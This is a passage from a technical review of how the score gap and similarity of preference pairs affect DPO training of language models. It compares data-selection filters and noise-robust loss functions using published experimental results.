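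Measurements give little support for the assumption. Pang and colleagues found a negative correlation between score gap and embedding distance, so closer responses tended to have wider gaps. *When Distance Distracts* (2025), a study of reward models, found that reasoning pairs were much closer in the model's internal representation than chat and safety pairs. Many reasoning pairs contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one. Pairs with closer representations also produced weaker updates, even when the reward model's error was the same.

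In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) report both properties for several datasets built from UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from one model and kept the two whose scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, differed most.

| Model that wrote both responses | Average edit distance, in tokens | Average score gap × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 229 | 4.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 370 | 1.70 |
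| LLaMA-2-7B | 427 | 2.82 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 427 | 2.01 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 434 | 4.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 526 | 2.13 |

The pairs with the most similar text had nearly the widest gap. Across the six averages, the correlation between edit distance and gap is −0.47. Six averages are too few to establish a negative relationship, and edit distance also depends on length, but there is no sign that similar text goes with a small gap.

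In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "noisy" for a third kind of closeness, in which the reference model assigns the two responses similar likelihoods. Such pairs can have a wide score gap and quite different wording, and the researchers argue against discarding them. Their method tries small random changes to the model, checks whether each one makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, and combines the results into an estimated direction for the update. They report evidence consistent with less displacement, but nothing guarantees that the combined update raises the chosen response's probability.

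### DCRM: score gap relative to distance

Huang and Goyal combine score gap and similarity in one measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the score gap, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The reasoning is that a model learns from every difference between two responses, including differences in tone or layout unrelated to quality. DCRM estimates how much of the total difference is an improvement. If the two responses have exactly the same score, DCRM is zero, however similar the texts are.

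Two solutions that differ by one token, with a score gap of 0.04 and a log-probability difference of 2, have a DCRM of 0.0025. Two essays with the same score gap, an edit distance of 500 and a log-probability difference of 100 have a DCRM of about 0.000017. DCRM is therefore higher for pairs with similar text and a clear winner, but some of these pairs would be risky according to the original edit-distance account of displacement.

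Huang and Goyal tested DCRM by selecting either the pair with the widest gap or the pair with the highest DCRM from the same pool of responses. They trained models with DPO and compared their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and a statistical correction removes the effect of length.

| Model trained | Source of responses | Widest gap | Highest DCRM |
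|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2B | itself | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B | 23.0% | 26.7% |

The average gain is about 1.8 points. For LLaMA-3.2-1B's own responses, choosing pairs by DCRM cut the edit distance by 18% and the log-probability difference by 47%, but the score gap by only 15%. A dataset builder can therefore choose more similar pairs and keep most of the score gap.

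Across datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. The DCRM correlation is only slightly stronger than the one for log-probability difference. It was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations. Datasets with similar responses also tended to come from a single model, often the one being trained, so the negative correlations with distance may partly reflect which model wrote the responses.

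The score gap contributed most. When Huang and Goyal ignored it and chose the two most similar of LLaMA-2-7B's own responses, the win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full measure. The untrained model's win rate was 12.6%, so even the most similar pairs helped a little. Leaving out edit distance instead of the score gap raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score.

### Displacement or label noise?

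Pang and colleagues found that training on the closest pairs gave the worst win rates, and they suggest that subtle differences between similar responses destabilize the gradient and cause displacement. They call this a "potential reason", and their experiments do not establish it. In an appendix, they compare several remedies for displacement on UltraFeedback, but they report only win rates, not whether chosen responses lost probability.

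None of the remedies beat plain DPO, which had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%. Filtering by CHES gave 8.1% with 90% of the pairs kept and 6.2% with half kept. Three losses designed to protect the chosen response's probability gave 4.3–4.6%. If displacement were the main problem, at least one remedy should have helped. The test is weak, though, because the losses may have needed different settings, and the CHES filter kept far more than 15% of the pairs, the level at which it stopped working in the refusal experiment.

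A simpler explanation is that the model learns little from close pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO lacks a learning signal when the chosen and rejected responses come from very similar distributions, and that wide gaps help mainly because the chosen responses in those pairs are better. In the DCRM experiment, training on the most similar pairs produced a small gain, which fits this explanation better than the idea that such pairs harm the model.

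Labels can also matter a lot when the text stays the same. Huang and Goyal paired responses from a stronger and a weaker model and labeled each pair twice, once with a reward model and once by always preferring the stronger model's response. The labels differed on roughly 30% of pairs. Always preferring the stronger model's response lowered Gemma-2B's win rate from 22.4% to 16.8% and LLaMA-2-7B's from 14.1% to 13.3%. LLaMA-2-7B also picked up the stronger model's emojis and formatting. Both versions used the same response pairs, so similarity between the responses cannot explain the drops.

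There is therefore good evidence that displacement causes harm on tied refusals, but not yet that it does so on small-gap pairs in general. Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and tracked log-probabilities, while Pang and colleagues grouped them by score gap and tracked win rates. Linking the two results would require measuring both log-probabilities and win rates on the same groups, using pairs with equal CHES but different score gaps.

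## Training results with small-gap pairs kept, isolated or discarded

Several groups have trained models on close pairs alone, or removed the close pairs and trained on the rest. They mostly found that a model learns less from close pairs than from clear ones, but their results differ more on whether close pairs do any damage in a dataset that also contains plenty of clear ones.

### Training on one size of gap at a time

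The simplest design sorts a dataset by score gap and trains a separate model on each part. Pang and colleagues trained models on three 5,000-pair samples from UltraFeedback, and both the raw and the length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose with the score gap. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. But they contained different prompts, and the chosen responses in the wide-gap pairs were probably also better.

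Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, avoided both problems. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, they selected seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They built 21 datasets, one for each possible pairing of these seven positions, and trained four models on each dataset.

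Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC win rate rose from 23.75% before training to 34.63% after training on pairs in which the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response was one above it. With the same chosen response and a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate reached 48.18%. A smaller set of runs with 400 samples per prompt covers the intermediate steps.

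| Rejected response | LC win rate, chosen = highest score | LC win rate, chosen = 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |
| 1 SD above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| 2 SD below | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |

Most of the benefit comes from widening the gap from one standard deviation to two, which adds 11.6 points in the right-hand column. Widening it from two to four adds only 3.9.

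Label errors could explain part of the shortfall at the smallest gap. With a judge as noisy as the one in the earlier score-noise example, labels would be wrong on 16% of pairs one standard deviation apart and on 2% of pairs two apart. Wrong labels on 16% of pairs would cancel about a third of the push toward better answers, but the closest pairs in the right-hand column produced 58% less improvement than the best pairs, so label errors of this size can't explain the whole shortfall. Responses one standard deviation apart also differ less in quality, so the model has less to learn from them even when the label is right.

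The results in this table depend on more than the score gap. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 400 lies about three standard deviations above the mean. Pairing the top response with one at two standard deviations then gives about the same gap as pairing responses at two and one, yet it did worse, at 28.4% against 35.2%. The same happened when the gap was one standard deviation wider, at 42.3% against 46.8%. In both comparisons, the less successful pair had the better chosen response and the better rejected response. In the first, DPO was teaching the model to avoid an answer that outscored about 98% of what it normally wrote.

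Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which gives the widest gap, produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss Xiao and colleagues plotted, but a worse model than several narrower choices. The LC win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on outliers and support it with a derivation in which a wide score gap saturates the loss, but the derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which does not contain them. A simpler possible explanation is that the worst of 400 responses is often defective in some unusual way, and a model gains little from learning to avoid a defect it rarely produces.

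They recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as approximating the response two standard deviations below the mean, although it would average only 1.2 standard deviations below if the scores were normally distributed. According to the table, that difference matters little.

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used prompts with several constraints and defined the gap differently, as the number of constraints on which two responses differed. They had GPT-4o-mini check each response against every constraint. If the chosen response broke a constraint, they rewrote that constraint as its opposite, so "fewer than 200 words" became "at least 200 words". Every chosen response then satisfied its whole prompt. They trained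 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs with a gap of one, 5,000 with a gap of two and 5,000 with a gap of three or more.

On SysBench, a test of following system prompts over several turns, the three models satisfied 80.9%, 82.9% and 83.2% of constraints. The untrained model satisfied 71.9%, so even the closest pairs produced about 80% of the full improvement. Their share was smaller on Multi-IF, a second benchmark, where accuracy averaged over three turns was 66.6% before training, 67.0% after training on the closest pairs and 68.9% after training on the widest. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of wide gaps to checking errors, since a single mistaken verdict can erase a gap of one but not a gap of three. Their loss also sets a slightly larger target for the implicit margin when the gap is wider, so this is not quite a test of ordinary DPO.

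The pattern extends to image generators. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images for each prompt, which form six pairs, and scored them with a reward model called ImageReward. Training on the pair with the widest gap gave the fastest and largest improvement, the pair with the narrowest gap gave slow improvement, and all six pairs together came out in between. Adding the other five pairs to the widest one therefore seems to have weakened its effect.

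### Smaller gains or unstable training?

Chen, Lin and colleagues conclude that pairs with small gaps "degrade performance", but in their experiment the model trained on the narrowest pairs still improved, though it fell short of a model trained on wider pairs. Xiao and colleagues explicitly distinguish a smaller improvement from a decline. None of the 84 models they trained, on any pair type, ended below its starting point. Their closest pairs matched the highest-scoring response with one scoring two standard deviations above the mean. Training loss stagnated on these pairs, but the win rate was still nearly five points above the start.

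Those pairs were close but not tied. Pang and colleagues trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with identical scores, once using pairs where both responses scored high and once using pairs where both scored low.

| Model | Start, LC / raw | High-scoring ties, LC / raw | Low-scoring ties, LC / raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% / 10.2% | 2.7% / 6.3% | 2.9% / 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% / 1.2% | 4.2% / 2.4% | 3.3% / 1.9% |

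Llama got slightly worse and the other model slightly better. Llama's largest drop, 3.9 points in raw win rate, is between two and three standard errors, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the starting model one uses, so training on exact ties may have done it some harm. But with the paper's usual batch size of 128, 2,000 pairs make only about 16 updates, which is too few to show what a long run on ties would do.

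The clearest case of a model breaking down came from training on wide-gap pairs. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for two epochs on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the widest gaps, using a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of their usual 0.1. The models still answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell by more than 10 points. For Mistral, the average log-probability dropped from −400 to −1,400 for chosen responses and from −600 to −4,600 for rejected ones. This is severe likelihood displacement on pairs with clear labels. A lower learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented it.

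These results fit the earlier account of the gradient, in which consistent labels on clear pairs can move a model further from its reference model than near-tie labels, which partly cancel each other out.

### How a gap threshold works

If close pairs teach little, the obvious remedy is to leave them out. A threshold filter does this in four steps:

1. Score both responses in every pair.
2. Subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.
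3. Compare the difference with a gap threshold $\tau$.
4. Discard the pair if the difference is below $\tau$, and train on the rest with the ordinary DPO loss.

The filter takes almost no compute when the dataset already includes the scores. Other measures of difficulty can take a lot. Pang and colleagues needed 50 minutes on eight H100 processors to compute CHES scores for 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, while training on the whole dataset took about 40 minutes.

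A developer can set $\tau$ as a value, such as two points on a ten-point scale, or as a share of the data, such as the widest 10% of gaps. A fixed value that suits one judge may not suit another. A fixed share adapts to the scale, but it discards the same fraction of a very clean dataset as of a very noisy one. When scores are coarse, some shares also can't be matched exactly by a threshold alone. In UltraFeedback, about 12% of pairs are exact ties and 31% differ by half a point or less, so a developer who wanted to drop the closest 20% would have to choose at random among pairs with a gap of exactly half a point.

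When the labels and scores come from different sources, the filter should use the signed gap, because the absolute gap would keep pairs whose labels are probably reversed.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta filtered preference pairs by annotators' judgments instead of scores. Annotators marked how much better the chosen response was, and the developers trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better", discarding those with similar responses. Llama 2's reward models had near-chance accuracy on the weakest preferences, which shows why this filter was attractive.

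### Keeping a tenth of UltraFeedback

In the most detailed study of filtering, Deng and colleagues first compared small subsets of three datasets: TL;DR summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback. They scored every pair with a Skywork reward model and drew 2,000 pairs with the widest gaps in favor of the recorded label, 2,000 with gaps near zero and 2,000 with the widest gaps against it. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B on each subset and measured its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge.

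| Training data | TL;DR | Helpful and harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widest gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Random pairs | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Gaps near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| BeeS (described below) | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Whole dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with gaps near zero gave worse results than training on random pairs on all three datasets, by 5 to 10 points. Training on pairs with the most negative gaps gave far worse results on two of them. A signed gap threshold removes both groups, so when a filtered dataset beats a full one, some of the improvement comes from removing reversed labels. Developers cannot identify the reversed pairs from the loss curves, because training loss fell as fast on the pairs with the most negative gaps as on those with the largest positive gaps. On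 pairs with gaps near zero, it leveled off at a higher value.

The table also shows that the usefulness of a score gap depends on the model that measures it. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, training on the pairs with the widest Skywork gaps gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs. Deng and colleagues suggest that Skywork did not learn to judge the kind of preferences in this dataset.

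They also tried a second source of scores. They gave a small model a short round of DPO on 2,000 random pairs, then computed its implicit margin, without the factor $\beta$, on every pair in the dataset. Choosing the pairs with the widest margins worked very well on the helpfulness and harmlessness data (92.3%) and badly on TL;DR (30.8%). The small model's margins barely correlated with Skywork's gaps, and some pairs with wide margins had strongly negative gaps under Skywork. Two sources can correlate weakly with each other even if both track true quality to some degree. If each had a correlation of 0.3 with true quality and their errors were independent, their correlation with each other would be only 0.09.

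Two external reward models can disagree in the same way. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the widest gaps under one model could be ambiguous under another. A threshold based on one reward model therefore removes pairs with small gaps under that model but keeps others that have small gaps under a model of similar quality.

Their method, BeeS, is meant to keep only pairs that every source finds clear. It converts each gap $m$ to a number between 0 and 1 and then combines the numbers. For two sources,

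$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Here "clip" replaces a gap below $L$ with $L$ and one above $U$ with $U$. Deng and colleagues set $L = -2$ and place $U$ in the far upper tail of the gaps. If $U = 28$, a pair with gaps of 4 from both sources gets $P = 0.059$ and a pair with gaps of 8 and 0 gets 0.034, so the pair on which the sources agree ranks higher. A pair with a gap of −2 or lower from one source gets zero unless the other gap reaches $U$. $P$ is useful for ranking pairs, but it is not a believable probability that the label is right, because two gaps that clearly favor the chosen response should not give a probability of 6%.

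Deng and colleagues then used BeeS to select 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and did the same with a version of the dataset that has new responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Original, base model | Original, Instruct model | New responses, base model | New responses, Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
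| 6,000 random pairs | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| 6,000 widest Skywork gaps | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| 6,000 pairs chosen by BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs (about 60,000) | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

BeeS beat the full dataset every time with a tenth of the pairs. The paper reports an advantage of around four points, which is correct for the raw win rate, but the average length-controlled (LC) advantage is 2.4 points. The plain Skywork filter beat the full dataset on the new responses and lost to it on the original ones. A simple gap threshold therefore saved a lot of computation here but didn't reliably improve the model, while adding a second source improved it more consistently.

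The results held up reasonably well in other settings. On the original UltraFeedback, training on a 10% subset instead of all pairs raised the LC win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, using the subset made almost no difference (50.0% and 50.2%). The researchers also ran three rounds of training in which each model generated new responses to 20,000 prompts per round. Keeping only 5,000 pairs per round raised the final LC win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the Instruct model.

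### Raising the minimum gap from one point to five

The main evidence on the other side comes from Tsai and colleagues, who found in experiments run in 2024 that the minimum score gap hardly mattered. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds with Direct Nash Optimization, varying only that minimum. In each round, the model wrote several responses, GPT-4o rated them and its own answer from 0 to 6, and the model trained on the pairs that passed the minimum gap.

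| Minimum gap | Pairs selected | Average rating of rejected responses | LC win rate | Average answer length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% | 2,542 |

The untrained model's LC win rate was 31.71%, so training improved it at every threshold, and the five results lie within 2.4 points of each other. This could mean that close pairs are harmless, or that 1,815 clear pairs train the model about as well as 148,764 mixed ones. At 32 pairs per batch, 1,815 pairs fill about 57 updates and 148,764 fill about 4,650, not counting pairs replayed from earlier rounds. Because larger gap thresholds leave far fewer updates, a benefit from cleaner data could have offset a loss from less training.

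The experiment also provides little evidence about true near-ties, because even the smallest threshold excluded tied ratings. In the run with that threshold, the chosen responses averaged 5.78 and the rejected ones 3.70, a difference of about two points on a scale of six. The experiment had no unfiltered run for comparison.

The experiment also could not have detected a modest effect. The standard error of a raw win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 questions is up to 1.9 points, so a comparison of two runs would usually miss a difference of less than about five points, even before allowing for variation between training runs. Tsai and colleagues trained each model once. Another of their runs used the same minimum gap of two with different scripts and reached 43.90%, which is 6.2 points above the corresponding run in the table. That difference, whether due to the scripts or to chance, is larger than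 any difference between the thresholds tested.

Rosset and colleagues, who introduced Direct Nash Optimization in 2024, did compare filtering with training on all pairs. According to Tsai and colleagues, the comparison, which used a single base model and GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, favored filtering. The two findings are compatible because a lenient filter removes the pairs with the least reliable labels, while making it stricter mostly removes pairs whose labels were already right. The runs by Xiao and colleagues also show large gains at first and small ones after a gap of two standard deviations.

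The experiments also tested different conditions. Xiao and colleagues trained only on close pairs, and the result was much worse. Tsai and colleagues' most lenient run mixed close pairs with tens of thousands of clear ones, which could have pushed the model in a consistent direction while the errors on the close pairs partly canceled out.

### What else changes with the gap

A wide gap usually comes with other differences, and any of them could produce the better model.

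- Rejected responses are worse. In Tsai and colleagues' data, their average rating fell from 3.70 to 0.92 as the minimum gap rose.
- Chosen responses are often better, because a low-scoring response cannot lead by much. A model might improve simply by imitating them.
- Length differs. If the judge favors long answers, a gap threshold strengthens the link between length and winning.
- The mix of prompts shifts toward those on which the scores spread out.
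- Fewer pairs mean fewer updates, unless the researcher fixes the number.
- The judge that measures success may share the tastes of the judge that wrote the labels, so that pairs it finds clear teach the model to please it.

No experiment controls all of these. The table shows how five of them deal with four of the problems.

| Experiment | Same prompts | Chosen responses of equal quality | Same number of pairs | Evaluation independent of the labels |
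|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 5,000-pair samples | No | No | Yes | No, GPT-4 labels and a GPT-4.1 judge |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the same responses | Yes | Mostly, with ArmoRM labels and a different judge |
| Huang and colleagues | Not matched | Yes, each meets every constraint | Yes | On Multi-IF, where simple rules check the answers |
| Deng and colleagues, 6,000-pair subsets | No | No | Yes, against random pairs | Partly, since Skywork chose among GPT-4's labels |
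| Tsai and colleagues | No | Nearly, with average ratings of 5.8 to 6.0 | No | No, GPT-4o did both |

Xiao and colleagues' design is the strongest because it holds the chosen response fixed. Their results therefore count against the idea that wide gaps help only because the chosen responses are better. But when the chosen response is fixed, a wider gap always means a worse rejected response, so the design cannot separate the two effects. Comparing pairs with equal gaps at different quality levels would separate them. The few such comparisons in their table favor pairs in which both responses are somewhat worse, so the quality of the rejected response seems to matter apart from the size of the gap.

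Length is the least well controlled variable. Most of these studies report length-controlled (LC) win rates, but none matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs, from which a model would learn to write longer or shorter answers. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, answers grew shorter as the threshold rose. This may be because GPT-4o's answers, which were typically shorter, made up 35–38% of chosen responses at thresholds of three to five, compared with about 30% at one and two.

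The shared judge is a particular concern in Tsai and colleagues' study, as they acknowledge. GPT-4o wrote some of the responses, rated all of them, judged the final comparison and served as the opponent. Huang and colleagues' Multi-IF results are the least affected by this problem because they do not depend on a judge's preferences. Training on the widest-gap pairs gave scores about two points higher than training on the closest pairs, a much smaller difference than Xiao and colleagues found on AlpacaEval 2. The judge may not be the reason, since the tasks, gaps and losses also differ.

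### The prompts a filter removes

Applying a threshold across a whole dataset removes prompts as well as pairs, and some prompts are more likely to be removed than others. Suppose a developer samples five solutions to each math problem and keeps the problem only if at least one solution is right and at least one is wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the filter discards it with probability $p^5 + (1-p)^5$. That is 6% for a problem the model solves half the time, and 77% for one it solves 5% of the time. It is also 77% for a problem the model solves 95% of the time, but the model has less to learn from those. With 32 samples, the chance of discarding the hard problem falls to 19%, so more sampling can recover some of the hard prompts.

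On open-ended tasks, the amount of data lost by discarding small-gap pairs depends on how widely the judge spreads its scores. Suppose half of a dataset is math, where score gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, and half is creative writing, where they have a standard deviation of 0.5. Discarding every pair with a gap below 1 keeps 62% of the math pairs and 5% of the writing pairs, so the remaining dataset is 93% math. Scores on a general chat benchmark might barely change, even though the model would get almost no training on creative tasks such as naming a café. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of task would preserve the mix but keep noisier labels for writing. Xiao and colleagues did something similar for individual prompts by measuring each gap relative to the spread of scores for that prompt.

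Losing some prompts to filtering does little harm. Deng and colleagues noticed that small-gap pairs in their repeated rounds usually came from low-quality prompts, for which better sampling would not have helped.

Meta's developers had a related problem with filtering while building Llama 3, though they were filtering single responses for supervised training rather than preference pairs. They had earlier versions of the model grade coding examples for correctness and style, and kept only those that passed both. Benchmark performance fell, mainly because this strict filter removed a disproportionate number of the hard prompts. The developers then revised the responses to the most difficult prompts until they passed.

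## Loss functions that keep close pairs but trust them less

A threshold filter either keeps a pair at full weight or drops it, and dropping pairs removes some hard prompts from the training data. Several methods keep every pair and change its loss. The simplest assume one label error rate for the whole dataset. Others adjust each pair's loss according to its score gap or the margin the model assigns it during training.

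### One error rate for every label

Label smoothing treats each label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and trains on both possibilities at once. Eric Mitchell's 2023 version for DPO, called conservative DPO or cDPO, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss pushes the margin $m$ up with strength $(1-\varepsilon) - \sigma(m)$, which reaches zero at $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, margins settle at about 2.2, whereas the hard labels in plain DPO keep pushing the margin up however large it already is.

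Robust DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the loss for the reversed label and rescales the result. Writing $\ell(m)$ for $-\log\sigma(m)$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped, the $\ell(-m)$ terms from correct and flipped labels cancel on average, leaving $\ell(m)$, the loss that correct labels would have given.

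cDPO weakens every label's pull toward the chosen response, while robust DPO strengthens it. Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, cDPO adds $\varepsilon m$ to the DPO loss and robust DPO subtracts $\varepsilon m/(1-2\varepsilon)$ from it. Luo and colleagues relate both to the exact negative log-likelihood of a label under a known flip rate, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$. The table shows each loss's pull at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

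| Loss | Model contradicts the label ($m=-3$) | Start of training ($m=0$) | Model agrees ($m=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Only the exact likelihood sharply reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns very low probability, as it eventually does to flipped labels on clear pairs.

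A single label-noise rate suits near-ties badly because their labels are wrong more often than average. In the earlier score-noise example, 20% of all labels were wrong, but the rate was 45% at an observed gap of 0.1 and 1% at a gap of 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO gives every pair a target margin of 1.39. Targets that matched each label's reliability would be 0.2 at a gap of 0.1 and 4.6 at a gap of 2.

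Giving robust DPO the correct flip rate for a near-tie doesn't help either. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$ the divisor is 0.1, so the first update is ten times as large as in plain DPO, in both signal and noise. The Adam optimizer, common in these experiments, largely cancels this constant factor because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. But the pair's gradient weight barely falls as the model learns. It starts at 5 and stays above 4.5 however wide the margin becomes. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the formula divides by zero, since coin-flip labels contain no preference to recover.

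*Provably Robust DPO* reports that its loss beat both DPO and cDPO, including in a test with Llama-2-7B as the trained model and GPT-4 as the judge. Luo and colleagues also found that robust DPO did best when they flipped 10–30% of UltraFeedback labels and gave cDPO and robust DPO the true flip rate. Against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, the average win rate was 45.3% for robust DPO, 40.7% for plain DPO and 36.8% for cDPO. The pulls in the table suggest a reason, since cDPO's runs out first and robust DPO's last. Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random, so a single flip rate was correct for every pair, which would not be true of near-ties.

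### Soft labels from the score gap

Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), by Kim and colleagues, sets the target separately for each pair. It turns the score gap $g$ into a preference probability and trains the model to match it:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma g), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MMPO}} = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Using the same $p$ for every pair gives cDPO, and $p = 1$ gives plain DPO. The pull on the implicit margin $m$ is $p - \sigma(m)$, so the margin settles at $\gamma g$. In effect, the soft label accounts for the dissenting votes that a single hard label leaves out.

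The two café names have a gap of 0.5, and the answers to the question about Australia's capital have a gap of 9. A scale of $\gamma = 0.3$ roughly reproduces an example in the MMPO paper, where a gap of 3 gives a target of 0.7 and a gap of 9 gives 0.95.

| | Café names | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label: target | 1 | 1 |
| First pull | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pull at a margin of 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
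| Final margin | no limit | no limit |
| Soft label: target | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| First pull | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Pull at a margin of 1 | −0.19 | 0.21 |
| Final margin | 0.15 | 2.7 |

The two pairs train the model equally with hard labels, but with soft labels the near-tie starts with about a twelfth of the clear pair's pull, and its soft label then keeps its margin small. If the near-tie's label is wrong, the initial pull in the wrong direction is 0.04 instead of 0.50. If the clear pair's label is wrong, the soft label only reduces that pull from 0.50 to 0.44, so MMPO gives little protection against a judge's serious mistakes.

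The scale $\gamma$ determines what counts as close. Kim and colleagues tuned it on validation accuracy. To match how often labels are right, $\gamma$ should depend on the error in the scores. In the score-noise example, $\gamma$ of about 2 gives nearly the right probabilities (0.73 at a gap of 0.5, where 72% of labels are correct). A noisier judge would require a smaller value. No value of $\gamma$ removes a bias such as a bonus for length, because the bonus widens the gap and so raises the target.

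MMPO helped most on noisy human data. Kim and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on SHP, a set of Reddit answers scored by users' votes. Plain DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while MMPO raised it to 7.23. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 7.40 and MMPO 7.53 with the 7B model, and 6.09 and 6.10 with the 2B model.

### Weights and target margins

Multiplying a pair's loss by a weight changes how fast the model learns from the pair, but not the margin that minimizes the loss. With a hard label that margin is infinite, so down-weighting the pair only makes its margin grow more slowly.

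Unlike the other methods here, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives more weight to pairs with small preference margins, as estimated by a reward model, and less to pairs with large ones, on the view that small-margin pairs are the most informative. The paper tests the method on one model family and one summarization task, and leaves noisier preference data to future work.

The earlier batch of 32 pairs with 95% reliable labels and 32 with 55% reliable labels shows how such weights affect the first update when all the pairs concern the same behavior.

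| Treatment of the 55% pairs | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Double weight | 3.1 |
| Same weight as the others | 5.2 |
| Soft labels on all pairs | 11.5 |
| Discarded | 11.7 |
| Best possible weight (1/47 of the others') | 11.7 |

Giving small-margin pairs extra weight makes sense only if their labels are reliable. If the labels are mostly noise, soft labels do nearly as well as the best weights, but so does discarding the pairs. Keeping near-ties then adds almost nothing to what the model already learns from clear pairs. Any benefit has to come from something missing from the clear pairs, such as creative prompts on which scores rarely differ by much.

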